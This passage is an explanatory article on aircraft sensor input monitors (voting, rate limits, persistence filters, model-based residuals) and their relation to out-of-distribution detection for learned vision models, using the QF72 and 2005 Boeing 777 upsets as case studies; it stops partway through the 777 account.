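# Avionics input monitoring and out-of-distribution detection for learned models

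## What does an input monitor protect against, on an aircraft and in a learned model?

An input monitor is hardware or software that determines whether a system may use a piece of incoming data. Airliners have carried such monitors for decades. Their flight computers use measurements of speed, height and angle, and the sensors that supply them sometimes fail, so a monitor checks the values first. It uses simple tests of whether a value is physically possible, whether it is changing faster than it plausibly could, and whether it agrees with the other sensors of the same quantity. If the sensors disagree, the monitor also checks how long the disagreement has lasted.

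A learned model is a function fitted to data, here usually a neural network whose weights are fixed after training. Such models tend to do well on inputs that resemble their training examples and worse on inputs that don't, and a neural network can give a wrong answer with high confidence. An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector scores how unfamiliar an input is and rejects it if the score passes a threshold. Like an aircraft's input monitor, it checks data before the function uses it, and either accepts or rejects it. The two protect against different things, though, which is easiest to see by following one input through each kind of system.

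### From vane to elevator

Angle of attack is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If it grows too large, the wing stalls and lift drops sharply. A small vane on the fuselage measures the angle by turning with the airflow. *In-flight upset 154 km west of Learmonth, WA* (2009), an interim accident report by the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), describes how the Airbus A330 handles this measurement. The aircraft has three vanes, one on the left of the forward fuselage and two on the right. Each feeds its own air data inertial reference unit (ADIRU), which turns probe and inertial measurements into airspeed, altitude, angle of attack and attitude. The ADIRU compares two copies of the signal from its vane and passes the value on if they agree. All three ADIRUs send their values to each of the three primary flight control computers (PRIMs). One PRIM, the master, calculates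 how far the control surfaces should move and sends commands to the computers that drive them.

The computers generate some of those orders themselves. In the A330's "normal law", its usual mode of control, they keep the aircraft inside a predefined safe envelope whatever the crew do with their sidesticks. When the measured angle of attack passes a threshold, the PRIM commands nose-down elevator to prevent a stall. Above Mach 0.65, a separate function can add up to 6 degrees of elevator to compensate for a tendency of swept-wing aircraft to pitch up at high speed. Both functions use the angle of attack they receive, so a false high reading has the same effect as a real approach to the stall.

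On 7 October 2008, flight QF72 was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth when one of its three air data inertial reference units (ADIRUs) began sending brief false spikes in many parameters, including angle of attack. About two minutes later, the flight computers commanded 10 degrees of nose-down elevator out of a maximum of 15, with 4 degrees from the stall protection and 6 from the pitch-up compensation. The nose dropped to 8.4 degrees below the horizon and the aircraft lost 650 feet. The captain reported that when he pulled back on his sidestick, nothing happened at first. Investigators later tested the angle-of-attack vane and found no fault, and the other two ADIRUs had worked correctly. The false value arose in the ADIRU, between the vane and the flight computers, which is a good reason to check data at the point of use as well as at the source.

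### From camera to runway

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) studies a system that uses a camera rather than a vane. The camera photographs the ground ahead during landing, and a neural network draws a box around the runway. The runway's position in the image is then used to calculate the aircraft's distance along the approach and its vertical and lateral angles to the runway. The network is a small version of YOLO, a widely used family of object detectors, which the team tuned on 6,410 synthetic pictures of 22 runways. If the box is in the wrong place, the calculated aircraft position will be wrong, and so will any steering based on it.

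The A330 can compare three measurements of angle of attack. The runway finder has no independent second reading to compare with its first because, as Dario and colleagues point out, there is no straightforward alternative to a neural network for reading an image. Satellite navigation and inertial sensors can still confirm that the aircraft is within its operational design domain (ODD), the stated operating conditions under which a learned component is designed to work. Here the ODD includes a cone of permitted approaches, from 3 to 0.08 nautical miles out, with roll within 10 degrees either way and a vertical path angle between 2.2 and 3.8 degrees. It also requires clear daylight and no bad weather.

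### False, or only unfamiliar

A sensor monitor tests whether a measurement is false, meaning that it doesn't match the physical quantity being measured. An OOD detector tests whether an input is unlike the data the model learned from, and an accurate input can still be unlike that data.

In fog, a working camera produces an accurate picture of fog. A second camera beside it would produce the same grey image, so comparing the two would not reveal a problem. Yet a network trained only on clear days may put the runway in the wrong place. To create this situation, Dario and colleagues added artificial fog, brightness changes, two kinds of blur and random noise to 2,212 test images, at three levels of severity, and left the recorded position and attitude of the aircraft unchanged. A monitor that checks position and attitude against the approach cone cannot detect any of these changes. The fog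 breaks the written ODD, which rules out bad weather, but a monitor can enforce that limit only if it has a measurement of the weather, and the dataset contained none.

The opposite case is a false reading that looks ordinary. *Performance Analysis of Fault Detection Systems*, by Wheeler, Seiler and colleagues, models an aircraft climbing gently from 200 metres with two altitude sensors that measure air pressure. A fault adds a constant 335 pascals to one sensor's measurement, which at that height makes it read about 28 metres low. An OOD detector that checked only for the usual range of altitudes would accept a reading of 172 metres, and a learned model would treat it as a good input. But the two sensors differ by far more than the monitor's threshold of 9 metres, so comparing them catches the fault with probability 0.9995 at each sample. In the paper's model, nearly all of the remaining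 misses occur when both sensors have failed by the same amount and so agree with each other.

The two kinds of check can overlap. Heavy noise from a failing camera is both false and unfamiliar, so either kind might stop it. An OOD detector that received both altitudes together could in principle flag a 28-metre gap between them, as a cross-channel comparison would, because few pairs in its training data would be that far apart.

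For a learned model, unfamiliarity matters only because it tends to go with error, and the two are only loosely linked. A network can generalise correctly to a picture unlike anything in its training set and fail on one that looks just like its training data. Dario and colleagues use the term model scope for the set of inputs on which a given model is acceptably accurate. The ODD, the set of permitted inputs, is different again, since only about 64% of the 12,212 training images in the public runway dataset they used fell inside the approach cone. An OOD detector measures whether an input is familiar, not whether it is permitted or whether the model will handle it correctly.

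### False alarms and missed detections

A monitor can make two kinds of error. It raises a false alarm when it rejects an input that was safe to use, and it makes a missed detection when it accepts an input it should have rejected. Wheeler and colleagues define both as conditional probabilities. The false-alarm probability is P(R₁ | H₀), the detection probability is P(R₁ | H₁), and the probability of a missed detection is 1 − P(R₁ | H₁), where H₀ means that no fault is present, H₁ that a fault is present, and R₁ that the monitor declares a fault. The conditioning matters because faults are rare, so a monitor that never raised an alarm would be right almost all the time but would detect no faults.

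For a learned model, "fault" needs a replacement, and the choice affects the monitor's score. Dario and colleagues count an image as dangerous if the network misses the runway or draws a box that overlaps the true one too little. They then measure the dangerous images that the monitor accepts and the safe ones that it rejects. Rejecting a strange-looking image in which the network found the runway correctly is a false alarm for the aircraft, though it would count as a success in a test of unfamiliarity.

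Missed detections are the obvious danger. On QF72, the flight recorder captured 42 spikes in the angle-of-attack data from the faulty ADIRU, and the flight computers filtered out all but two. Those two led to two pitch-downs, which injured at least 115 people, 12 of them seriously.

False alarms reduce safety less noticeably, by discarding good equipment. According to the ATSB, if one ADIRU's angle of attack stays too far from the middle of the three values for more than a second, the PRIM ignores that unit's air data for the rest of the flight. If the rejection is mistaken, the aircraft has two sources instead of three, and if those two later disagree, comparison alone cannot show which is wrong. Certain combinations of failures also switch the aircraft from normal law to a mode with fewer protections. For the runway finder, one rejected image matters little, but a run of them would remove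 the computed position at a worse moment, during the last few miles before touchdown, and the crew or the autopilot would have to use something else.

A designer can usually reduce misses by tightening the threshold, but this causes more false alarms. In the altitude example, the false-alarm probability is 0.0271 per sample. At twenty samples a second, that produces a false alarm roughly every two seconds, which no crew would tolerate from an unfiltered alarm. Wheeler and colleagues chose their numbers to illustrate a method, not to describe a real product, but the arithmetic shows why avionics designers also require a disagreement to last before the system acts on it.

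### How rare a failure has to be

Aviation law ties the permitted frequency of a failure to the harm it does. The governing rule for large aeroplanes is section 25.1309, which has near-identical American and European versions. FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), a final rule of the US Federal Aviation Administration in force since 26 September 2024, defines the severity classes and gives the permitted frequencies in words. FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), which is guidance, gives three numerical figures for them. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency gives the same figures in its guidance on the rule, part of the collection that opens with EASA's *CS 25.1301 Function and installation*.

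| Class of failure condition | Typical effect | Permitted frequency | Average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin or rise in crew workload, possibly injuries | Remote | Order of 10⁻⁵ or less |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin, a crew too burdened to rely on, or serious or fatal injuries to a few people | Extremely remote | Order of 10⁻⁷ or less |
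| Catastrophic | Multiple fatalities, usually with loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable | Order of 10⁻⁹ or less |

The average is the number of times the condition is expected to occur over the life of every aircraft of the type, divided by the total hours those aircraft fly. The smallest figure comes from a rough estimate. According to EASA, serious accidents from operational and airframe causes historically occurred about once per million flight hours, and aircraft systems accounted for about a tenth of them. That gave a target of 10⁻⁷ per hour for all systems together. Regulators then assumed, "arbitrarily" in EASA's word, that an aircraft has about a hundred potentially catastrophic failure conditions, and divided the target by a hundred to get 10⁻⁹ per hour for each.

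Even if a design meets the probability figures, no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. The FAA describes the figures as guidelines, and meeting them provides "some, but not necessarily sufficient, evidence" of compliance.

The limits apply to what happens to the aircraft, not to the monitor alone, so the share of hazards a monitor can miss depends on how often they occur. Under EASA's guidance, an attitude display that is wrong by more than 5 degrees in pitch or 10 in roll is generally dangerous, and the chance of showing such an error without a warning should be extremely remote, or about 10⁻⁷ per hour. Airbus put the mean time between failures of QF72's model of ADIRU at about 17,500 flight hours. If every one of those failures produced a dangerously wrong attitude, which is certainly too pessimistic, a monitor could miss about one in 570 and stay within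 the limit. If the hazard is an ordinary change in the weather, such as fog, it occurs far more often than once in 17,500 hours, and a monitor facing the same limit has to miss a much smaller share of cases.

### Three tests for a monitor

Reliability here means that missed detections are rare enough, given how often bad inputs occur and how much harm a miss can do. It also requires that the monitor itself is still working. A monitor's failure goes unnoticed until there is a bad input to catch, and section 25.1309 sets specific limits on such hidden failures.

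Coverage evidence shows that a monitor handles every kind of case it is meant to catch, which a good average does not show. Airbus told the ATSB that the A330's processing would stop a steady drift in angle of attack, any single spike and most groups of spikes, but it could not stop one particular pattern of spikes, which occurred on QF72. EASA accordingly expects applicants who rely on a warning to verify that the sensors and logic behind it trigger properly across different causes, phases of flight, operating conditions and environments. Engineers can at least begin to list the ways an angle-of-attack vane might fail, but nobody has a comparable list of the ways a photograph can be unfamiliar to a learned model.

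Controlling false alarms means keeping rejections of healthy sources rare over hours of real flying, and limiting how much function is lost when one occurs. EASA's definition of a failure covers loss of function as well as malfunction, so a monitor that shuts off a healthy source has caused a failure, and the safety assessment has to count it.

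## How do avionics sensor checks work?

Most checks on an airliner's sensors are short pieces of logic. *Enhanced Fault Detection and Diagnosis Solutions for Air Data Systems* (Goupil, 2026), which Airbus wrote for an EASA research project, describes current certified practice as mainly consistency tests, cross-checks, built-in tests and inspection. According to *Turning model-based FDIR theory into practice for aerospace and flight-critical systems* (Zolghadri, 2017), the principles have changed little since the 1960s, although software has largely replaced the analogue hardware. A flight computer applies the automatic checks, some of which need only one source, to each new sample.

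### Checks on one source

Many sensor units report whether they are working. *A Correct by Construction Fault Tolerant Voter for Input Selection* (AP, Babu and John, 2025) presents an avionics voter, designed and verified with a theorem prover, in which each reading includes a measured value and a status, good or bad. The unit sets this status itself, using built-in tests of its electronics. The check accepts a value only if its status is good. This catches dead units and lost power but misses faults that the electronics cannot detect. If ice jams a vane, for example, the circuits behind it still work and report the wrong angle with a good status.

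Built-in tests also limit how long a broken monitor can go unnoticed. On Airbus fly-by-wire aircraft, a computer typically tests itself and its peripherals when the aircraft powers up, and therefore at least once a day (Briere, Favre and Traverse, 2001, *Electrical Flight Controls, From Airbus A320/330/340 to Future Military Transport Aircraft*).

Next comes the range check, which accepts a value x only if

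x_min ≤ x ≤ x_max.

A broken wire often drives a signal to the end of its scale, and a range check catches that on the first sample. But the check passes any false value inside its limits, which have to be wide enough to allow for unusual flight conditions. Goupil's fault-free test cases for new air data monitors, for example, include flights near and in a stall, where a working angle-of-attack vane reads a high angle. A range check would therefore pass a false reading of 11 degrees in cruise, because the aircraft can fly at that angle in other conditions.

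A rate limit bounds the change between samples taken a time Δt apart:

|x_now − x_previous| ≤ r · Δt.

If a rate check compares each sample only with the previous one, a reading that jumps from 4 to 11 degrees and stays there fails only at the jump. The next sample passes because it matches the one before. Comparing each sample with the last accepted value helps for a while, but the permitted change grows as that value ages. At a limit of 10 degrees per second, a 7-degree error becomes acceptable after 0.7 seconds. A rate check therefore catches spikes and the start of a sudden step but misses constant errors and slow drifts. It can also reject good data. In one of Goupil's test gusts, a 30-knot headwind builds up over two seconds, so airspeed rises by about 15 knots per second with every sensor healthy.

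A frozen sensor passes both tests because its output stays in range and never changes. Rejecting any signal that has not moved for several minutes could also reject healthy ones. *From theory to flight tests* (Goupil, Dayre and Brot) points out that a long-range aircraft can spend hours in cruise without any noticeable change in its flight parameters, so a healthy signal may differ from a frozen one only in its noise.

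### Comparing sources

A second sensor of the same quantity can expose a false value that is steady and in range. The computer has no access to the true value, so it can test only whether the sensors agree. AP and colleagues start from a noise bound δ, meaning that a healthy unit reads within δ of the truth. Two healthy units can then differ by at most 2δ, when one reads high and the other low. The comparison rule follows:

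if |x₁ − x₂| > 2δ, at least one of the two units is faulty.

Comparing redundant sensors catches a constant error, a drift that has grown large enough, and a frozen sensor once the real value moves, but it misses small errors. AP and colleagues prove that a unit can be wrong by 3δ without any comparison revealing it, where δ is the largest error a healthy unit can have. Suppose δ is 0.5 degrees, two vanes read 4.5 and a third reads 5.5. No two readings differ by more than 1 degree, the limit for healthy vanes, so all three pass. If the true angle is 5.0, all three are healthy. If it is 4.0, the third vane is wrong by 1.5 degrees, yet the readings are the same. With enough healthy units, their voter flags every error above 3δ and clears every unit within δ, and they show that no algorithm can guarantee more.

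To isolate m faulty units that still report good status, the voter needs at least 2m + 1 units reporting good status. Three sensors can therefore isolate one such fault, and two can isolate none. This assumes that the faulty units are in the minority, but EASA cites recent safety events in which one cause affected two or more air data values consistently, and neither individual checks nor cross-checks detected the problem.

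### One value from three

The control laws need a single angle of attack, so the computer combines the sources while it monitors them. Engineers call this consolidation. The simplest method is median selection, which uses the middle value. Berdjag, Cieslak and Zolghadri (2013), in *Fault Detection and Isolation of Aircraft Air Data/Inertial System*, describe a weighted version as current industrial practice. The computer sorts the three values and calculates

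x_c = 0.25 · x_low + 0.5 · x_middle + 0.25 · x_high.

It rejects a source that stays outside a threshold around x_c for a set time.

Suppose the three vanes read 4.0, 4.2 and 11.0 degrees. The median is 4.2, while the weighted rule gives 1.0 + 2.1 + 2.75 = 5.85. The control laws receive roughly 5.85 until the computer rejects the bad source and averages the other two, which gives 4.1. The angle of attack used for control then drops by 1.75 degrees in one sample, although the true angle has not changed. However, the weighted rule smooths noise better than the median when all three sensors are healthy.

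*Soft Computing Applications in Aircraft Sensor Management and Flight Control Law Reconfiguration* (Oosterom, Babuška and Verbruggen, 2002) describes a conventional design that reduces the error by limiting how far the two outer values may lie from the middle one. For example, with a limit of 1 degree, the 11.0 would be treated as 5.2.

| Rule | Output before rejection | Output after rejection | Jump |
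|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 4.2° | 4.1° | 0.1° |
| Weighted | 5.85° | 4.1° | 1.75° |
| Weighted, outer values limited to 1° from the median | 4.4° | 4.1° | 0.3° |

The weighting affects the monitor as well as the output. If two sources agree and the third is wrong by d, the weighted value moves by d/4, which puts the bad source 3d/4 from the reference and the good ones d/4 from it. With a threshold T, the monitor misses any error smaller than 4T/3, and an error larger than 4T makes the good sources fail too. In the example, the good readings are 1.85 and 1.65 degrees below 5.85, so a threshold of 1.5 would put all three sources outside. Limiting the outer values avoids this. So does measuring each source's distance from the median, as the A330's computers do for angle of attack. *A Fault Integrator Based Vote&Monitor Design for Gracefull Degradation* describes a design for Turkish Aerospace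 that also uses distance from the median.

### Waiting before rejecting

A single failed comparison is weak evidence of a broken sensor, because vibration or cosmic radiation can corrupt a sample without damaging the unit. A persistence filter therefore reports a fault only after the test has failed for a set period, called the confirmation time. In the simplest version, a counter goes up by one at each failed sample and returns to zero at each good one. AP and colleagues use this rule, and their voter permanently isolates a unit once its count reaches the limit.

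Returning to zero makes the filter blind to faults that come and go. A sensor that is wrong on every second sample never gets beyond a count of one. A fault integrator, the alternative that Oosterom and colleagues describe, counts up quickly when a source disagrees and down slowly when it agrees:

```
if |x - reference| > threshold:
    count = min(count + 2, LIMIT)
else:
    count = max(count - 1, 0)

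if count == LIMIT:
    reject the source and keep it rejected
```

At 100 samples per second and a limit of 100, the integrator rejects a source with a steady fault in half a second. If the fault is intermittent, the count tends to climb when the source disagrees more than a third of the time. For example, a sensor whose error oscillates once a second with an amplitude twice the threshold is outside the threshold two-thirds of the time, in stretches of a third of a second. A counter that requires half a second of unbroken disagreement would never reject this sensor, but the integrator would reject it in under a second. Neither method catches brief spikes separated by long gaps.

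The source can still do harm during the wait, so the designer has to decide what value the control laws receive until it ends. Oosterom and colleagues simulated a pitch-rate sensor that suddenly cut out. The conventional voter's output jumped once when the sensor failed and again when the monitor rejected it, and both jumps reached the elevator. The voter of AP and colleagues holds its previous output if its selected unit fails a check, and reports how many cycles old that output is. Holding a value hides a spike, but the method needs careful design, and the weakness in the A330's filtering on QF72 was in how it held values.

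Rejection usually latches, meaning the source stays out even if its readings recover. This prevents a faulty unit from returning and causing another jump. AP and colleagues soften this rule when the selected unit is gone and the voter cannot identify any other as healthy. The voter then marks its output "unidentifiable" and holds the last value for a limited time, in case the disagreement clears.

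Even logic this short is easy to get wrong. Arslan and colleagues found three logic errors in their voter when they tested it with hand-written sequences, which reached 62% test coverage. Automatically generated sequences then raised coverage to 100%. Coverage measures how much of the algorithm the tests exercised, not how many kinds of sensor fault the voter can catch.

### When two sources remain

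With one source gone, there is no middle value, so the computer averages the remaining two, and half of any error in either reaches the output. In the conventional scheme that Berdjag and colleagues describe, if the two differ by more than the threshold, the computer cannot tell which has failed, so it discards both and uses the last correct value. For angle of attack, that value soon becomes wrong if the aircraft manoeuvres.

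In the design that Oosterom and colleagues describe, the flight control system instead stops using that kind of measurement. Airbus's normal control laws need at least two independent sources that agree. After double or triple failures, the computers can no longer compare independent sources, so they switch to a direct law in which the control surfaces directly follow the stick.

This is also why some aircraft need more than three sensors. On the aircraft that Oosterom and colleagues studied, losing the pitch-rate signal would be catastrophic. With three sensors, the signal would be lost at the second failure, so they calculate that the design needs four.

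### Choosing the threshold and the time

Briere and colleagues write that the threshold settings must be "wide" enough to prevent unwanted disconnections and "tight" enough that the aircraft can tolerate whatever goes undetected. The lower bound is the sum of the differences expected between two healthy channels, including those caused by sensor inaccuracy, mechanical alignment and computers sampling at slightly different moments. As an illustration, if each vane may be wrong by 0.5 degrees, alignment adds 0.2 degrees between them, and samples taken 40 milliseconds apart add another 0.2 while the angle changes at 5 degrees per second, two healthy readings could differ by 1.4 degrees, and a threshold below that could cause false alarms.

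The upper bound on the threshold and confirmation time depends on how much error the aircraft can tolerate. Airbus engineers assess how errors that go undetected within those settings would affect handling and structural loads. For control surfaces that oscillate because of a fault, Lavigne, Zolghadri and colleagues (2008) explain in *Oscillatory Failure Case detection for new generation Airbus aircraft* that the load studies set the amplitude to detect and the time allowed for each surface. If a surface runs away in one direction, the monitor must act before the surface has moved more than a few degrees from its trimmed position. For example, if the surface moves at 10 degrees per second, the structure allows 3 degrees, and the error crosses the threshold at 1 degree, the monitor has 0.2 seconds to confirm the fault.

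Raising the threshold and lengthening the confirmation time both reduce false alarms, but they also delay detection. If a sensor drifts at 0.1 degrees per second, raising the threshold by half a degree delays detection by five seconds. The same increase adds almost no delay for a sudden 7-degree error. Adding half a second of confirmation time delays detection by half a second in both cases. A higher threshold also lets some small errors go undetected indefinitely. A longer confirmation time does little to prevent false alarms from turbulence or manoeuvres that outlast it, which matters when calculating false alarms per flight hour.

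According to Berdjag and colleagues, engineers must choose thresholds in advance for every possible flight scenario, which involves long and costly experiments. Goupil's fault-free test cases include ten seconds of full back stick, sideslip, a wind that reaches 90 knots in 190 seconds, and four wind profiles reconstructed from real incidents, one of them with a minute and a half of severe turbulence. They also include a very long steady cruise, to check that no algorithm slowly diverges or saturates. A new monitor should raise no alarm in any of these cases, though Goupil acknowledges that nobody can test every combination of manoeuvre, weather and configuration.

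Goupil and colleagues say that the probability of a fault occurring and going undetected must be below 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. They also want false alarms to be rarer than failures of the flight control computer, because needless disconnections would make the aircraft less reliable in service.

### Checking a sensor against physics

Comparison between identical sensors has an obvious limit when they share a cause of failure. Analytical redundancy gets an independent check from a physical model instead of another sensor of the same type. The model predicts what a sensor should read from other measurements, and the monitor tests the difference, called the residual:

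residual = measured value − predicted value.

The rest is familiar, because the residual then goes through a threshold and a confirmation time.

Airbus used a simple version on its earlier fly-by-wire aircraft. When only one inertial unit supplies pitch rate, the computer uses that rate to estimate the load factor (lift divided by weight) and compares the estimate with the accelerometer readings. In a steady pull-up with the wings level, the load factor is roughly 1 + Vq/g, where V is true airspeed, q is pitch rate in radians per second and g is gravitational acceleration. At 240 metres per second, a pitch rate of 1 degree per second should produce a load factor of about 1.43. If the accelerometers read 1.0, one of the inputs is wrong.

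Angle of attack is harder to check. *A Review of Fault Diagnosis Techniques Applied to Aircraft Air Data Sensors* (Lopes, Travé-Massuyès and colleagues, 2024) describes the two main kinds of model. A kinematic model subtracts the wind from the aircraft's velocity over the ground, then uses the aircraft's attitude to find its forward speed u and downward speed w along its own axes. The angle of attack is arctan(w/u). This calculation doesn't use a vane, but it needs the wind as an input. At 450 knots, an unmeasured vertical wind of 10 knots changes the result by about 1.3 degrees, as large as many of the errors a monitor would need to find.

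A dynamic model also accounts for the forces on the aircraft. Lift equals dynamic pressure times wing area times a lift coefficient that depends on angle of attack. In steady level flight, lift equals weight, so the weight and angle of attack imply an airspeed. Comparing this with the measured airspeed could reveal an error that all the airspeed probes share, but it requires a good model of the lift coefficient, which changes with flap setting and speed. Lopes and colleagues warn that such models are not always reliable.

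A good enough prediction can also replace a lost sensor, and engineers then call it a virtual sensor. Goupil and colleagues tested two virtual sensors on a case built from flight data, in which two of three airspeed measurements went wrong together. An ordinary vote would have selected the faulty pair. The virtual sensors stayed close to the third measurement, and the algorithm selected that measurement after a slight transient.

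False alarms remain a problem. *FDI Design and Verification using a High-Fidelity Industrial Airbus Nonlinear Simulator* (Rosa, Fabrizi and Kerr, 2017) describes a system that combines simple checks for limits and unrealistic steps with model-based checks on airspeed and angle of attack. The system missed the fault in one of 2,106 simulated runs with faults, and raised a false alarm in 2.0% of another 2,106 runs without faults. That is far more false alarms than an airline would accept, although a percentage of test runs does not convert directly into a rate per flight hour.

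### The monitor certified on the A350

At least one model-based monitor has entered service. Zolghadri reports that a method he developed with Airbus was certified on the A350 and has been flying since January 2015. Goupil and colleagues describe an A350 monitor from the same collaboration. Keijzer, Engelbrecht and colleagues (2023) confirm in *A sliding mode observer approach to oscillatory fault detection in commercial aircraft* that the aircraft carries a certified solution of this kind. The certified system monitors the actuators that move the control surfaces, not the air data sensors.

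The fault is an unwanted oscillation, usually caused by a faulty electronic component or a mechanical breakage, that shakes the control surface and puts extra load on the structure. To detect it, the flight computer feeds the commanded position into a mathematical model of a healthy actuator, subtracts the prediction from the measured position, and looks for an oscillation in the residual. The A380 already had a certified monitor that worked this way. Its model was only approximate, so there was a residual even without a fault, and the detection threshold had to be higher than that residual.

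For the A350, Airbus and the University of Bordeaux kept the model and the decision rule but added a form of Kalman filter, which repeatedly predicts a value and corrects it with the next measurement. At every sample, the filter estimates the actuator's position together with model parameters that vary in flight. The prediction then fits the individual actuator better, so the fault-free residual is smaller and engineers can lower the threshold. Goupil and colleagues report that this halved the smallest oscillation the monitor can detect while keeping false alarms within operational requirements. Airbus had a commercial reason to do this work, because earlier detection lets designers make the structure lighter.

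Zolghadri finds few real applications of advanced fault detection in aerospace, despite a very large academic literature. He argues that good average performance is not enough for a flight-critical system, and that a method should be judged by how it behaves in extreme and unusual conditions. He adds that a crude method that engineers can tune properly may work better than a complex one that they cannot. His paper describes a second monitor, for runaway control surfaces, that raised no false alarms on an Airbus test bench and was at least as fast as the existing check in all but one of the reported cases. It used about 0.1% of the flight computer's processing time. By 2017 it had reached level 5 on the nine-level scale that industry uses to rate a technology's readiness for service.

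## When have avionics sensor checks failed, and why?

On Qantas flight 72, only one of the three sources of angle of attack was wrong, which a system that compares all three should handle easily. *In-flight upset* (2011), the ATSB's final report on the accident, traces the failure to the way the flight computers combined and filtered the three readings.

### The gap in the A330's filter

For most measurements, the A330's flight computers use the median of three values. Angle of attack is different because two of the three vanes are close together on the right of the fuselage. In December 1991, during a test flight of the A340, which shares the system, both right-hand vanes were temporarily wrong together. The computers rejected the left-hand vane, the only correct one. Airbus redesigned the algorithm to average one vane from each side:

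angle of attack used = (AoA 1 + AoA 2) / 2.

An error in either vane's reading shifts this average by half the error, so Airbus added protections. A rate limit restricted how fast the average could change. If AoA 1 or AoA 2 was too far from the median of all three readings, the computer ignored both and kept using the last valid average for 1.2 seconds. Meanwhile, the one-second test described earlier, which rejects a unit's air data for the rest of the flight, kept running.

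Airbus considered 1.2 seconds the longest that the aircraft could rely on an old value while manoeuvring. The computer therefore had to accept a new value before it could start another hold. According to the ATSB, it accepted the average of AoA 1 and AoA 2 for one sample, without applying the rate limit or comparing either reading with the third vane. If a second spike was present at that moment, it affected the value the computer used.

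Airbus reproduced the first pitch-down in simulation with this sequence:

| Time from start of first spike | AoA 1 | AoA 2 | What the computer does | Value used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 0 s | 2.3° | 2.3° | Averages the two readings | 2.3° |
| 0 s | 50.6° | 2.3° | Starts the hold and the one-second test | 2.3° |
| Before 1 s | 2.3° | 2.3° | Continues the hold, but does not reject the unit because the spike has ended | 2.3° |
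| 1.2 s | 50.6° | 2.3° | Ends the hold and accepts one unchecked average | About 26° |
| About 1.6 s | 2.3° | 2.3° | Applies the rate limit as the value returns to normal | Falling from 26° |

The rate limit prolonged the spike's effect because it applied to the drop back from 26 degrees but not to the initial jump. A spike that lasted about 0.4 seconds after the hold kept the two nose-down functions active for about 1.8 seconds, during which the captain's sidestick had no effect on pitch. The second pitch-down was more complicated, and Airbus needed at least four spikes and two hold periods to reproduce it.

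Each flight computer has two channels that calculate the same commands and compare the results. Different teams wrote the software for the two channels, which guards against coding mistakes, but they worked from the same specification, so both channels had the same gap. This was a common-mode failure, in which one cause makes several redundant channels wrong together. The channels disagreed during the pitch-downs only because they sampled the readings at slightly different times.

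### How altitude became angle of attack

The ADIRU sends each measurement as a 32-bit word, with a label for the type of measurement and a data field for its value. The ATSB concluded that many of the spikes arose when the unit's processor combined the data for one measurement with the label for another. The size of the angle-of-attack spikes fits this explanation. The bit that represents 45 degrees in an angle-of-attack word represents 32,768 feet in an altitude word, and the bit for 5.625 degrees represents 4,096 feet. Together they give 50.625 degrees or 36,864 feet, close to the aircraft's altitude of 37,000 feet. Some later angle-of-attack spikes did not match the altitude at the time, but 88% of the spikes in Mach number matched it exactly.

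The unit ran its range checks before it assembled the data words, so they could not catch an error introduced during assembly. Two Mach spikes reached 1.016, above the unit's limit of 1, but the unit still sent them marked as valid. A later check would not have caught the false angle of attack of 50.6 degrees, because the limits were −40 and +90 degrees. The flight computers had a tighter limit and would have switched off the stall protection if the value they used had exceeded 30 degrees, but averaging brought the false reading down to 26.

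Investigators never found the trigger. They considered a software bug, a hardware fault, temperature, vibration and electromagnetic interference, and judged each unlikely. A high-energy particle from the atmosphere could have struck one of the unit's chips, but they had too little evidence to tell.

The algorithm relied on readings being trustworthy as soon as the hold ended. Airbus had also assumed that the algorithm could withstand any fault in a single ADIRU. In its safety assessment, Airbus identified only one way for false data to cause such a pitch-down, which was for two units to fail together.

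In the redesign described by ATSB (2011), Airbus kept the average of AoA 1 and AoA 2 but removed the 1.2-second hold. The new software also checks each angle-of-attack signal for oscillation or inconsistency over time and, if it finds a problem, rejects that unit's air data for the rest of the flight. This closes a gap in the one-second test, which a unit could pass indefinitely while sending false values in short bursts. Qantas finished installing an interim version on its A330s in November 2009.

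### Why the design still met the safety limit

By the final count, at least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured. The ATSB still classed the failure as hazardous rather than catastrophic, because it thought the same fault was very unlikely to cause the loss of an aircraft or many deaths.

The 10-degree elevator command was already close to the most that the pitch-up compensation and stall protection could produce. They could do less near the ground, because the pitch-up compensation works only above Mach 0.65 with the flaps and landing gear up. Below 500 feet, the stall protection acts only after two seconds of high readings, and the one-second test would reject a faulty unit before then. When Airbus simulated a false command just above 500 feet, the aircraft lost less than 100 feet even if the pilots did nothing.

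The guidance in force when Europe certified the A330 allowed a hazardous failure to occur between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹ times per flight hour. The A330 and A340 had flown more than 28 million hours with one such upset, which gives

1 / 28,000,000 ≈ 3.6 × 10⁻⁸ per flight hour.

That is about a third of the maximum, so the ATSB found that the design was within the permitted range. It still called the flaw "very undesirable" and a significant threat to the people on board.

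One event is weak evidence for a rate, though. If the true rate had been 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, which is above the limit, there would still have been about a 5% chance of seeing no more than one upset in 28 million hours. Airbus's own target was also stricter than the rules required, at less than 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, and the observed rate was about 36 times that.

The ADIRU fault was also rare, with three known cases in more than 128 million hours of operation, or about 2.3 × 10⁻⁸ per unit hour. An A330 carries three units, so the chance that one develops the fault is about 7 × 10⁻⁸ per flight hour. In September 2006, the unit that later failed on QF72 produced false stall warnings for half an hour on the same aircraft without affecting its flight path. In December 2008, another Qantas crew switched off a faulty unit's air data after 28 seconds, and the recorders captured no angle-of-attack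 spikes.

The filter stopped nearly all the individual spikes, but one of the two known failures that sent false angles of attack to the flight computers caused an upset. The rate per failure matters more for safety than the rate per spike, because spikes from one broken unit are not independent trials. Once the fault begins, the unit keeps producing spikes that could form a pattern the filter misses.

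### A rejected sensor that came back

On 1 August 2005, three years before QF72, a Malaysia Airlines Boeing 777 had an upset off Western Australia because of a different weakness in handling failed sensors. The aircraft was climbing from Perth towards Kuala Lumpur when it pitched up near 38,000 feet and rose to about 41,000 feet, while its airspeed fell from 270 to 158 knots. The ATSB's 2007 report found that the aircraft's ADIRU had sent false acceleration values to the flight computers and autopilot.

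The 777 has one main ADIRU with redundant sensors, backed up by a simpler secondary unit. The main unit contains six accelerometers and can keep working after some of them fail, so an airline doesn't have to replace it at the first fault. One accelerometer had failed in 2001, and the unit had stopped using it. When a second failed on the 2005 flight, a software error let the unit use the first one again, although it was still producing false values.

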